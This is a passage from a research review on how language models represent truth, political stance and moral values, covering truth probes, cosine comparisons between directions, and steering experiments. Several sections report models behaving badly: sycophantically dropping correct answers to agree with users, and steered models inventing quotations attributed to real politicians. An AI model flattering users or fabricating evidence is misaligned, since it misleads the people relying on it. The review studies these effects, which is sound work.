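Results on generalisation may conflict because a network can have a general truth direction and several specialised ones at the same time, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and widely shared ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

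The same probes failed almost entirely on *sycophantic* answers, where the model abandoned its original answer to a science question because a user with impressive credentials preferred another. They also failed when the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, with an AUROC of about 0.55 in both cases. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on narrower data had not found.

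Ying and colleagues found the specialised directions by removing the shared ones from the activations and training new probes on what was left. Each probe still worked on the kind of statement it was trained on but was close to chance on the others. The specialised directions also had more influence on behaviour. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of them slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. The model might therefore not use a general direction to produce its answers, even if that direction is good for detecting falsehoods.

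Ying and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of comparing directions, which affects any test for geometric overlap. By the ordinary measure (the scaled dot product, or cosine similarity), their probes for definitions and for empirical facts were nearly at right angles. Yet the first scored 0.99 on the second's statements. The explanation is that activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, while the ordinary measure counts every direction equally. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

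cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

For example, activations might have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along each of two others. The probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) would then have an ordinary cosine of 0.1, which suggests they are nearly independent, but a weighted cosine of 0.999, because they give almost the same scores on those activations. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. A study could therefore find that a stance direction and a truth direction are almost at right angles even though the two probes rank real sentences in nearly the same order.

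### Context moves the reading

The text before a statement can also change its score, as it should when that text bears on whether the statement is true. Schouten and colleagues gave models a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a claim, such as "The children are wet". The probes generally responded to the description, but their scores also changed when an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters replaced it. Schouten and colleagues then shifted the description's activation along the truth direction, and the results suggest that the network uses this direction when it draws inferences from earlier text.

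*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far the truth direction turns when a relevant passage is added to the prompt. For each claim, the paper took the difference between the model's activations when it was about to give the true answer and when it was about to give the false one. It then calculated the angle between this difference with the passage and without it. In all four models the angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but it never reached zero. In three of the models it grew again in later layers for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training and for political claims checked by the website PolitiFact. A probe trained on statements alone may therefore misclassify political claims that come with supporting text.

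The largest changes come from conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", their factuality probe reversed along with the model's answers. They then trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it would follow the facts rather than the expected reply. Next, they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The new probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences), answers that had counted as factual now counted as false.

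Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its mind. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung with whichever side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect. I think the role-play reading is the better one, because it would be strange for beliefs to reverse with every turn of a debate, but Lampinen and colleagues have not established the mechanism.

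The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Larger models thus seem to represent truth more consistently across sentence forms, as Bao and colleagues found, but less consistently across conversations. Neither group tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far either trend continues in the leading systems of 2026.

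### What does a truth probe do with "abortion is wrong"?

A probe is a formula that returns a score for any text, including a question or a recipe, so a score of 0.9 for "abortion is wrong" doesn't by itself show that the network represents it as a fact.

Some studies have applied probes to moral statements that people largely agree on. Ying and colleagues' ethical examples pair an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, with the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Probes trained on ordinary facts distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones. The network might represent these verdicts as true, as what most people think, or as the reply an assistant ought to give. Lampinen and colleagues' results give some support to the last possibility, because a probe they trained on ethical questions also reversed on opposite day.

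*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two sets of exam questions about morality. A nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 on "moral disputes" and 0.72 on "moral scenarios". Both sets have answer keys. The first is mostly about what has been argued in applied ethics, and the second asks whether an act is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards, so a model can answer both correctly without taking a side on abortion.

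No known study applies a factual truth probe to contested value claims. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) come closest in *Persona Perspectives*, which tests probes on disputed *empirical* claims. They trained the probes on thousands of uncontroversial statements drawn from Wikipedia, with no persona in the prompt. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to 360 claims about subjects such as climate change, COVID-19 and election integrity. They expected liberals to endorse half of the claims and conservatives to endorse the other half.

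When the model had no persona, the standard linear probe gave the liberal claims a median 86 percent probability of being true. The liberal persona raised this to 98 percent, and the conservative persona lowered it to well below 50. Conservative claims also scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, though many still counted as false. The model itself seldom denied climate change, even when given a Republican persona. The probes' accuracy on ordinary facts stayed high throughout, except that one of the three kinds of probe fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models and found only one significant shift in the unexpected direction, from one probe on the smallest Gemma model.

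The output of a separate probe for contested moral questions, trained on acceptable and unacceptable actions, shifted even more with the persona. The median probability it gave that actions favoured by conservatives were acceptable was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona, depending on the kind of probe, and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one.

On disputed empirical claims, a truth probe behaves partly like a stance probe. As the persona account predicts, the changes are concentrated where the two sides disagree. This is evidence that stance is entangled with whatever the probe measures. But a shift caused by a one-line prompt is weak evidence that the model's underlying beliefs about election fraud have changed, because the model may again be role-playing. Training a persona into the weights is a separate test.

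### What else could move the score?

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards conservative opinions, and the probe's score for "A higher minimum wage destroys many jobs" rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The researcher would need to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the model's beliefs have changed.

The sentence may only have become more *likely*, since conservatives say it more often. Marks and Tegmark have good evidence that truth probes don't just measure likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated Spanish statements, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets like these. Their intervention test is less reassuring, because pushing false statements along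 the likelihood direction moved the 13B model's answers 0.70 of the way to "true". Truth and likelihood were almost interchangeable in the statements used for that test. The steering researcher should therefore record each sentence's probability before and after steering, to see whether the score rises by more than the change in probability would predict.

*Coherence* can distort the probe's score if the claim follows other text from the steered model. A paragraph about struggling small businesses could raise the score for a claim about job losses because the claim fits what came before. Scoring each claim without any steered text before it removes this problem.

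If the probe tracks what most people say, steering might change whose statements it reflects. The claim about jobs could then score higher because it is common among conservatives, even though the model's own estimate of its truth stays the same. Testing the probe on popular misconceptions unrelated to politics would help check this. If it scores them as true before any steering, it at least partly measures popularity, and the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is weak evidence that the model's beliefs changed.

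*Polarity* could produce a political pattern by accident. If the liberal claims in a test set mostly affirm ("Human activity is warming the climate") and the conservative ones mostly deny, steering that affected only the model's representation of "not" would appear to change its view of climate science. Including every claim in both affirmative and negated form, and using a probe from the middle layers, guards against this.

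Role-play is the hardest of these to exclude, because it can change only the disputed facts and leave ordinary ones alone, just as a real change in political beliefs would. One approach is to ask the model to scrutinise its beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this on models given false facts by prompting or fine-tuning. Truth probes tended to classify both kinds of false fact as true, but when a further prompt encouraged scrutiny, the scores fell more for the prompted falsehoods than for the trained ones. The steering researcher could add a similar prompt and see whether the score for job losses returns to 0.4. Since instructions can change the truth direction, the probe would first need retraining on ordinary facts under the same prompt.

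## How are political and moral stances represented, and do they overlap with truth?

Measuring the angle between stance and truth requires finding a direction for each. Researchers look for both with the same methods, but stances are harder to label than factual statements because a view on immigration, for example, has no correct answer to look up. Many studies therefore label text by who wrote it or whose voice the model is imitating.

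### Finding a political direction

Kim and colleagues prompted three small chat models with unfinished sentences such as "In 2019, [name] said that", each naming one of 552 American politicians, mostly members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure that places lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their voting records. For politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Probes fitted to shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

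The models might have memorised the lawmakers' voting scores, which are public. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting, to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by the company Ad Fontes Media. Memorised scores couldn't produce that result, so the models seem to represent the politics of lawmakers and of news outlets along a shared direction. The models may still have relied on reputation, since plenty of text describes Fox News as conservative.

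For *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the text of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, without the writers' names, and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to predict the writer's party. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance, but the AUROC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and stayed above that in later layers. At layer 18, where Tam did most of her analysis, it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of the training. When she asked the model for the writer's party, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. That figure is lower partly because many tweets have no political content, but Tam also concludes that the model encodes more about partisanship than its answers show.

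The difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations did much worse than the trained probe at layer 18, with an AUROC of 0.715. Tam infers that partisanship occupies several dimensions. It may, but the gap isn't good evidence for that, because the trained probe is also a single direction. A network with only one partisan feature could produce a similar gap. Suppose a toy network's activations have two numbers, and changing the party shifts both by 2. Suppose also that variation unrelated to party follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 in the first number and 1 in the second. The difference of means weights both numbers equally and has an AUROC of 0.71, while a trained probe gives the noisy first number little weight and reaches 0.93.

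The choice of method can also change the measured overlap. In the toy example, the two estimates of the same feature are 43 degrees apart, so they could form quite different angles with a truth direction.

Tam's *sparse autoencoder* provides better evidence that partisanship has several parts. It is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the ten dictionary entries that weighed most in predicting party, five corresponded to recognisable talking points. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration over tax collection and immigration enforcement, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights. This suggests that the partisan direction partly tracks topic, so a tweet could get a Republican score for mentioning crime and inflation, whatever position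 it takes on them.

A text's score on this direction doesn't measure the model's own stance either. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam gave the same model 84 unfinished sentences, including "Abortion access in America should be" and "Evolution by natural selection is". Almost all scored on the Republican side of zero, but the model completed them with balanced summaries.

One way to get closer to a model's own values is to label its answers. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. They sorted a model's answers by whether they expressed a given value, such as benevolence or power, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations to get a direction for that value. They did this once with no instructions and once after telling the model to prioritise the value. The two directions for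 the same value overlapped, but each also had a component that the other lacked. A direction found by asking a model to speak as a conservative is therefore an imperfect guide to the direction of its default opinions.

### More than left and right

A single left–right axis can also merge views that don't always go together. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of France's National Front, which many people call far right even though it supports left-leaning economic policies. They split politics into four dimensions: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global or national), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). For each of 970 news headlines, GPT-4o wrote statements from opposing points of view, so both sides address the same topic, unlike in congressional tweets.

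In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28, the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the network separates the concepts as it processes the text. But they computed each vector as the direction along which pairs of statements differed most, which early in the network may reflect wording more than politics. This method was also the worst of the three they tried at distinguishing left from right. Either way, measuring overlap only at layer 8 would lead to a very different conclusion than measuring it only at layer 28.

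Separating the dimensions also helped the probes generalize. Probes trained on a single left–right axis did well on statements like those in the training data but worse on statements from political quizzes, while probes for the separate dimensions stayed accurate on both.

### Moral judgments

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. They used 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar varied independently. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while the ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a correlation of 0.46. For example, the model rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical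 sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

A second set of sentences added an irrelevant object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and only 0.30 with the object's log retail price. This result is more relevant to entanglement with facts, because a price is a fact. But it is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for the economic value of each *sentence*, which might reasonably include the value of a donated kidney, and Cho and colleagues have no human ratings for comparison.

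Morality affected the grammar and price ratings, but grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings. The activations showed a similar pattern. At layer 21 of Qwen, sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. When Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along the moral direction, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral content had been interfering with the price ratings. They reversed the component because removing it hadn't given reliable results in their validation tests, so the effect doesn't show what happens when moral information is absent.

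Limited network capacity probably doesn't explain the problem, since larger models were no less prone to it than smaller ones. It varied more by model family than by size. The grammar effect appeared mostly in open models, but the price effect also appeared in some closed ones, including GPT-5.4 nano. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of the word "good" in training text cause the problem.

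Other studies test whether models represent different kinds of moral concern separately. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, lists six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a distinct direction for each foundation. These directions form during pre-training and change in later training, and their arrangement matches how people perceive morality. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, also found six separate directions in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. They all pointed partly the same way, with an average cosine of 0.26 between pairs.

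Under the theory, care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, a division that predicts people's politics. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups. But six directions can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached statistical significance whatever the data. The probes also separate morally charged sentences from neutral ones, so they detect that a text is about loyalty whether it praises or condemns it. A stance direction would have to distinguish praise from condemnation.

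*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) addresses this kind of confusion. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A network component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. Liga, Yu and Magnini therefore wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a single respect. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence. One evidence pair contrasts verifying a surprising statistic before citing it with just trusting it. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

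Liga and colleagues found that attention heads identified as moral were part of a general circuit for evaluation. In each of 14 models, they took the ten heads that an earlier search had picked out as moral, copied each head's output from the better version of a pair into the worse one, and measured how far the answer moved. Those heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other judgments of conduct (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90.

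The dictionary features that had seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the cue word. In one small Llama model, their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally", and on neutral prompts it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was the last word. The models represented which kind of standard applied, since they could correctly name it 81 to 92 percent of the time, but this information had only a small effect on their verdicts.

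This matters for truth because the same heads respond to both the mocking of a child and the careless use of a statistic. But using evidence carelessly is different from making a false claim, and Liga and colleagues didn't test whether these heads also distinguish true claims from false ones.

### How large does a cosine have to be?

To interpret a cosine similarity, we need to know how large a cosine would arise by chance. The squares of the *n* coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random vector of that length each square averages 1/*n*. The cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction behaves like one of these coordinates, so its standard deviation is 1/√*n*. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. Around 95 percent of random pairs will have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

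A cosine of 0.1 in that model is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. It is still small, because only 1 percent (0.1 squared) of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Random vectors are also too easy a comparison, because real probes have things in common that random vectors lack. Reblitz-Richardson shows this with probes for six concepts unrelated to morality, such as tense, number and sentiment. When each probe contrasted its concept's sentences with closely matched neutral versions, the average cosine between probes was 0.013. Using one shared pool of neutral sentences for all six raised it to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations.

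The moral foundations, which had individually matched sentences, passed this test at 0.26. However, Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that they share emotional charge rather than morality. The cosine between moral directions also depends on the method. Averaged across layers, it was about 0.22 for trained probes and 0.41 for differences of means.

A convincing comparison of stance and truth would therefore include control directions built the same way from sentences about, for example, sport or cooking. If the political and sport directions both had a cosine of 0.1 with the truth direction, that overlap would not be evidence of a specific link between politics and truth.

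### The angles researchers have measured

Very few studies report the angle between a truth direction and anything like a stance direction. The most direct measurement is in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which is mainly about sycophancy. Pandey built an opinion direction by contrasting agreement and disagreement with contested claims that have no factual answer, and a factual direction by contrasting true and false statements, much as Marks and Tegmark did. In five models, the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.14.

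Pandey calls these directions orthogonal. That is a reasonable description of the size of the overlap, because the cosine of 0.14, squared, is only 2 percent. It is less secure as a claim that the overlap is due to chance, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions a cosine of 0.14 would be about nine standard deviations from zero. Pandey's opinion direction also separates agreement from disagreement rather than one political position from another, so a model that agreed that taxes should rise would be on the same side of it as a model that agreed that they should fall.

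The attention heads that mattered most for agreeing with opinions were often the same ones that mattered most for judging facts and for going along with users' mistakes. The three sets had between 51 and 1,755 times as many heads in common as expected by chance. The shared heads seem to handle both opinions and facts but write the results in different directions.

Silencing attention heads that two functions share can change one function while barely affecting the other. When Pandey silenced the heads shared by sycophancy and factual judgment in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with users' mistakes 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed (from 69 to 70 percent).

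*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports the only other known measurement, a cosine of −0.003 between the direction for truth and the direction for what a historical persona would endorse. No known study reports the angle between a liberal–conservative direction and a truth direction, although published probes of both kinds exist for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why a right angle would not settle it

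Truth and politics could still be entangled even if the angle between their directions were 90 degrees. One reason is that truth may occupy more than one dimension. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. If truth were a single axis, the two probe directions would be exact opposites. With the better kind of probe, they were far enough from opposite to fill almost two dimensions.

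A stance direction can have a cosine of 0 with the usual truth direction and still lie entirely within the plane that represents truth. For example, if "is true" lies along the first axis of the plane and "is false" along the second, the usual truth direction, true minus false, is (1, −1). A stance direction of (1, 1) is perpendicular to it, but moving along the stance direction raises the readings for both "true" and "false". To detect this overlap, a researcher would have to compare the stance with the whole plane, by taking the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with two perpendicular directions in the plane. The result here is 1, the maximum, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

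Truth directions also differ between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes from different tasks had cosines below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. The paper calls cosines below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", which is a loose use of the term, since 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. A political direction could therefore be at right angles to the truth direction for city locations but overlap with the one for claims about jobs and wages. Ying and colleagues showed that even probes at nearly right angles can give almost the same scores on real sentences.

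Later layers can also combine directions that start out separate. For example, one number in a layer might be 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, while another is 1 for claims that suit the model's politics and 0 for the rest. These two directions are at right angles. If a component in the next layer adds the numbers and makes the model agree whenever the total exceeds 0.8, the model will agree with every true claim and also with every false claim that suits its politics. This mixing can't be detected from the angle between the directions in the earlier layer. The heads that Pandey and Liga and colleagues found to be shared between different kinds of judgment could plausibly mix directions this way, but neither study shows that they do.

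Finally, the angle can change with the prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words along a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. With no persona, a word's positions on the two axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under a liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. Under a conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end were nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.79. The angle between the axes also changed, from nearly a right angle to cosines of about 0.4 to 0.5 in magnitude. Seven other models changed in similar ways. The good–bad axis is not a true–false axis, but a study that measured the angle only without a persona would have missed this overlap.

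The method Cho and colleagues used for grammar and prices suggests a test that doesn't depend on a single angle. They wrote sentences in which two properties varied independently and checked whether the network's readings of them did too. The same could be done for truth and politics, as in these examples about the American minimum wage:

| | Suits supporters of a higher minimum wage | Suits opponents |
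|---|---|---|
| True | The federal minimum wage has not risen since 2009. | Most American workers earn more than the federal minimum wage. |
| False | Most American workers earn exactly the federal minimum wage. | The federal minimum wage rises every year. |

A researcher could check at each layer whether true sentences that suit one side get higher truth scores than equally true sentences that suit the other. The test could use a few hundred such sentences on many topics and be repeated under different personas, but no known study has done this.

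## Does steering a model's stance change what it states as fact?

The angle between two directions is at best a hint about what steering a model along one of them will do. Steering experiments measure the effect directly. Several have changed a model's politics or moral choices, and a few of these also tested its general knowledge. But no known study has steered a model's politics and then scored its answers to factual questions on the same political topics.

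### How hard to push, and where

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add a scaling factor, *n*, to the basic steering formula:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *n* × *v*

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the steering direction, scaled to length one, and *α* is the strength. Multiplying by *n* makes the same *α* comparable across layers. If *n* is the typical length of an activation, say 50, an *α* of 0.2 adds a vector of length 10. When *v* is at right angles to *h*, this turns *h* by only about 11 degrees.

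This push can be very large compared with how much activations normally vary along *v*. Along the partisan direction that Tam found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic tweet are 0.17 apart. In her follow-up study, Tam moved the model's score along that direction by 6 or 12, which is 36 or 72 times the gap. A model pushed that far may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so any strange output may not reveal much about how it normally connects politics with facts.

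The effect of steering also depends on the layer, and the best layer varies by property. Tam steered at layer 18 of 32 because the partisan direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for the steering to affect the text. In a similar Llama model, steering against agreement with the user worked best at layer 8 and did almost nothing at layer 24.

### Invented quotations

In her first study, Tam gave the model 150 unfinished sentences about contested subjects such as health care and taxes. As the model completed them, she pushed its activations politically left or right by 15 to 30 percent of their length. She also tried *ablation*, which removes the partisan component instead of increasing it.

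Steering reversed the model's verdict on some prompts. When pushed left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of insurance for every American, and when pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". On other prompts, only the style and the choice of authorities changed. Both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal, but the leftward one quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid and the rightward one cited medical associations. The defence of Obamacare after a rightward push suggests that the steering direction does not reliably control political stance, and Tam acknowledges in a follow-up that some pushes moved the text the wrong way.

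The model also invented evidence. Its attack on Medicare for All quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30 percent. In another output, it attributed remarks at a fundraiser to Barack Obama. It attributed statements to Anthony Fauci when steered left and to Marc Siegel, another doctor, when steered right. The people were real and the model got their general politics right, but Tam could find no record of their saying these things.

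Imitation of partisan writing explains the inventions at least as well as a change in the steered model's beliefs would. A model given an unfinished sentence may continue it as a newspaper column would, and columns quote people. One completion produced under ablation included a false byline and a date, so the model could invent details without being steered toward a partisan stance. Tam's table of examples has no column for the unsteered model, so it's hard to say how much the steering added. The model also had to represent Mo Brooks's politics correctly to attribute an attack on Medicare for All to him, so that part of its factual knowledge was still working.

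Little can be inferred from completions like the ones about a $15 minimum wage. When steered left, the model cited an Economic Policy Institute study in which about 41 million workers earn more. When steered right, it cited a Cato Institute study in which the average family pays about $1,200 a year. Tam doesn't say whether either study exists. The two claims don't contradict each other, since one is about how many people gain and the other is about a cost, so a model with a single, unchanged view of the minimum wage could have written both.

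Tam ran no factual benchmark, so her results can't settle whether steering a model's stance changes what it states as fact. She could have learned more by asking the model, while still steering it, how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, or whether Brooks had really said what the model claimed.

In the second study, Tam also steered with single dictionary features, such as one for anti-Biden rhetoric. On the prompt about federal diversity programmes, steering with that feature made the base model (the version before assistant training) call them "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. The partisan score at the steered layer necessarily moved by the same amount in both models, so it couldn't be used to tell which model's text would change. Some of these prompts were about science, but Tam compared the tone of the responses and did not score their accuracy.

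### General knowledge under steering

Most other studies of political steering measure only the output's politics. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) scores output by ideological keywords, and *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scores it by ideological skew and response quality. *IDEEA* (2026) steers both truthfulness and political leaning, but it treats them as separate targets and tests each separately.

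Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered a quarter of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and gave the model the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Its answers moved in the intended direction, and in English it still answered almost every question. In Turkish, steering it in a liberal direction raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8. If the researchers had tested facts in Turkish under the same steering, a drop in accuracy might have reflected only refusals and irrelevant replies.

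Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is one of the earliest tests and the closest to a direct one. It measured political answers and general knowledge in the same steered model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers varied the strength of each of 29 dictionary features related to social bias and political ideology from −20 to 20. They tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and with a set of biomedical questions. For all 29 features, strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range.

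Within the safe range, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, and turning up one for left-wing ideology reduced them by 47 percent. This is decent evidence that steering can change a model's stances without changing its general knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about the facts that partisans dispute, because few MMLU questions concern them. If 1 percent of the questions did, and steering made the model get half of those wrong, its score would fall by only half a point. Anthropic also warns that its accuracy estimates, based on ten sampled answers per question, are too noisy to detect subtle effects.

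The same study found that steering one stance could also shift another. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9 percent. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's score for age bias by 13 percent. The link between abortion and immigration would make sense if steering brings out a conservative persona. If it does, steering might also change what the model says about disputed facts, but the researchers didn't test any.

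Moral steering has similarly small effects on general knowledge. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to act as a person such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and must decide how much to return. Before deciding, the model read about something good, bad or neutral that Alex had once done. They used the difference between the model's activations for good and neutral histories as a steering direction, which moved its choices both ways. They then ran six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and compared the moral direction with random ones. The steered models' average changes in score ranged from a fall of 3.71 percent to a rise of 1.48 percent.

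*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that steering 11 models within the main range of strengths lowered their scores on 2,000 MMLU questions by at most 2.25 points. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), performance dropped at the extremes of the eleven strengths tested.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports the smallest changes, with steering altering factual fidelity by a few hundredths of a point on average. But the vectors for rival ethical frameworks had much the same effect. Because steering didn't favour one framework over another, the result can't show whether changing a model's ethics would change what it states as fact.

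### Damage that looks like a change of mind

A drop in accuracy under steering does not necessarily mean that the model's beliefs have changed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits, using 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 66 percent of the questions correctly when the request was put in the prompt, but 46 percent with Auto Steer. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 87 to 73 percent.

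Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Average coherence across the 14 requests also fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model's beliefs about chemistry changed. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the tag marking the final choice, and incoherent answers often lacked it. Accuracy was much higher, at 61 percent, when the model was steered to be "diplomatic and balanced", the closest of the 14 requests to a political instruction.

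The tests used only the tool's default strength, so weaker steering might have done less damage. The damage also depends on the steering method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one technique kept a 70-billion-parameter Llama within about 3 MMLU points of its normal score at every strength. Another lowered the score far more when steering for honesty, because it also steered harmless text that needed no correction.

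### Less agreement, even with the truth

Steering can also change how readily a model says yes. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a vector meant to stop Llama 3 8B Instruct from flattering its users. To make it, Buchan took the average activation when the model was about to disagree with a user and subtracted the average when it was about to agree:

*v* = mean(disagree) − mean(agree)

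Such a vector is usually tested by stating an opinion and checking whether the model agrees less often. Buchan gave the model both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations, such as a user who thinks the Earth is flat and another who thinks it is round, or users who disagree about whether cats are better than dogs. Before steering, the model tended to agree with whichever side the user took on seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as tea and coffee. On well-established facts, it usually endorsed the true side and almost never the false one.

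Steering reduced the model's agreement with correct facts by 20 percent, making it less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. Flattery fell much more. Buchan compared flattering and factual items that started with similar rates of agreement (93 and 96 percent, respectively). Steering reduced agreement by 89 percent on the flattering items and by 14 percent on the factual ones.

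If steering had made the model doubt that the Earth is round, the model should have become more willing to agree that the Earth is flat, but its agreement with the false statements stayed near zero. The simpler explanation is that steering made the model reluctant to agree with anyone, though that reluctance could also have hidden a small change in belief. Buchan suggests that the steering vector may overlap with the direction for refusing requests. Asking "What shape is the Earth?" would avoid this problem because the answer isn't yes or no.

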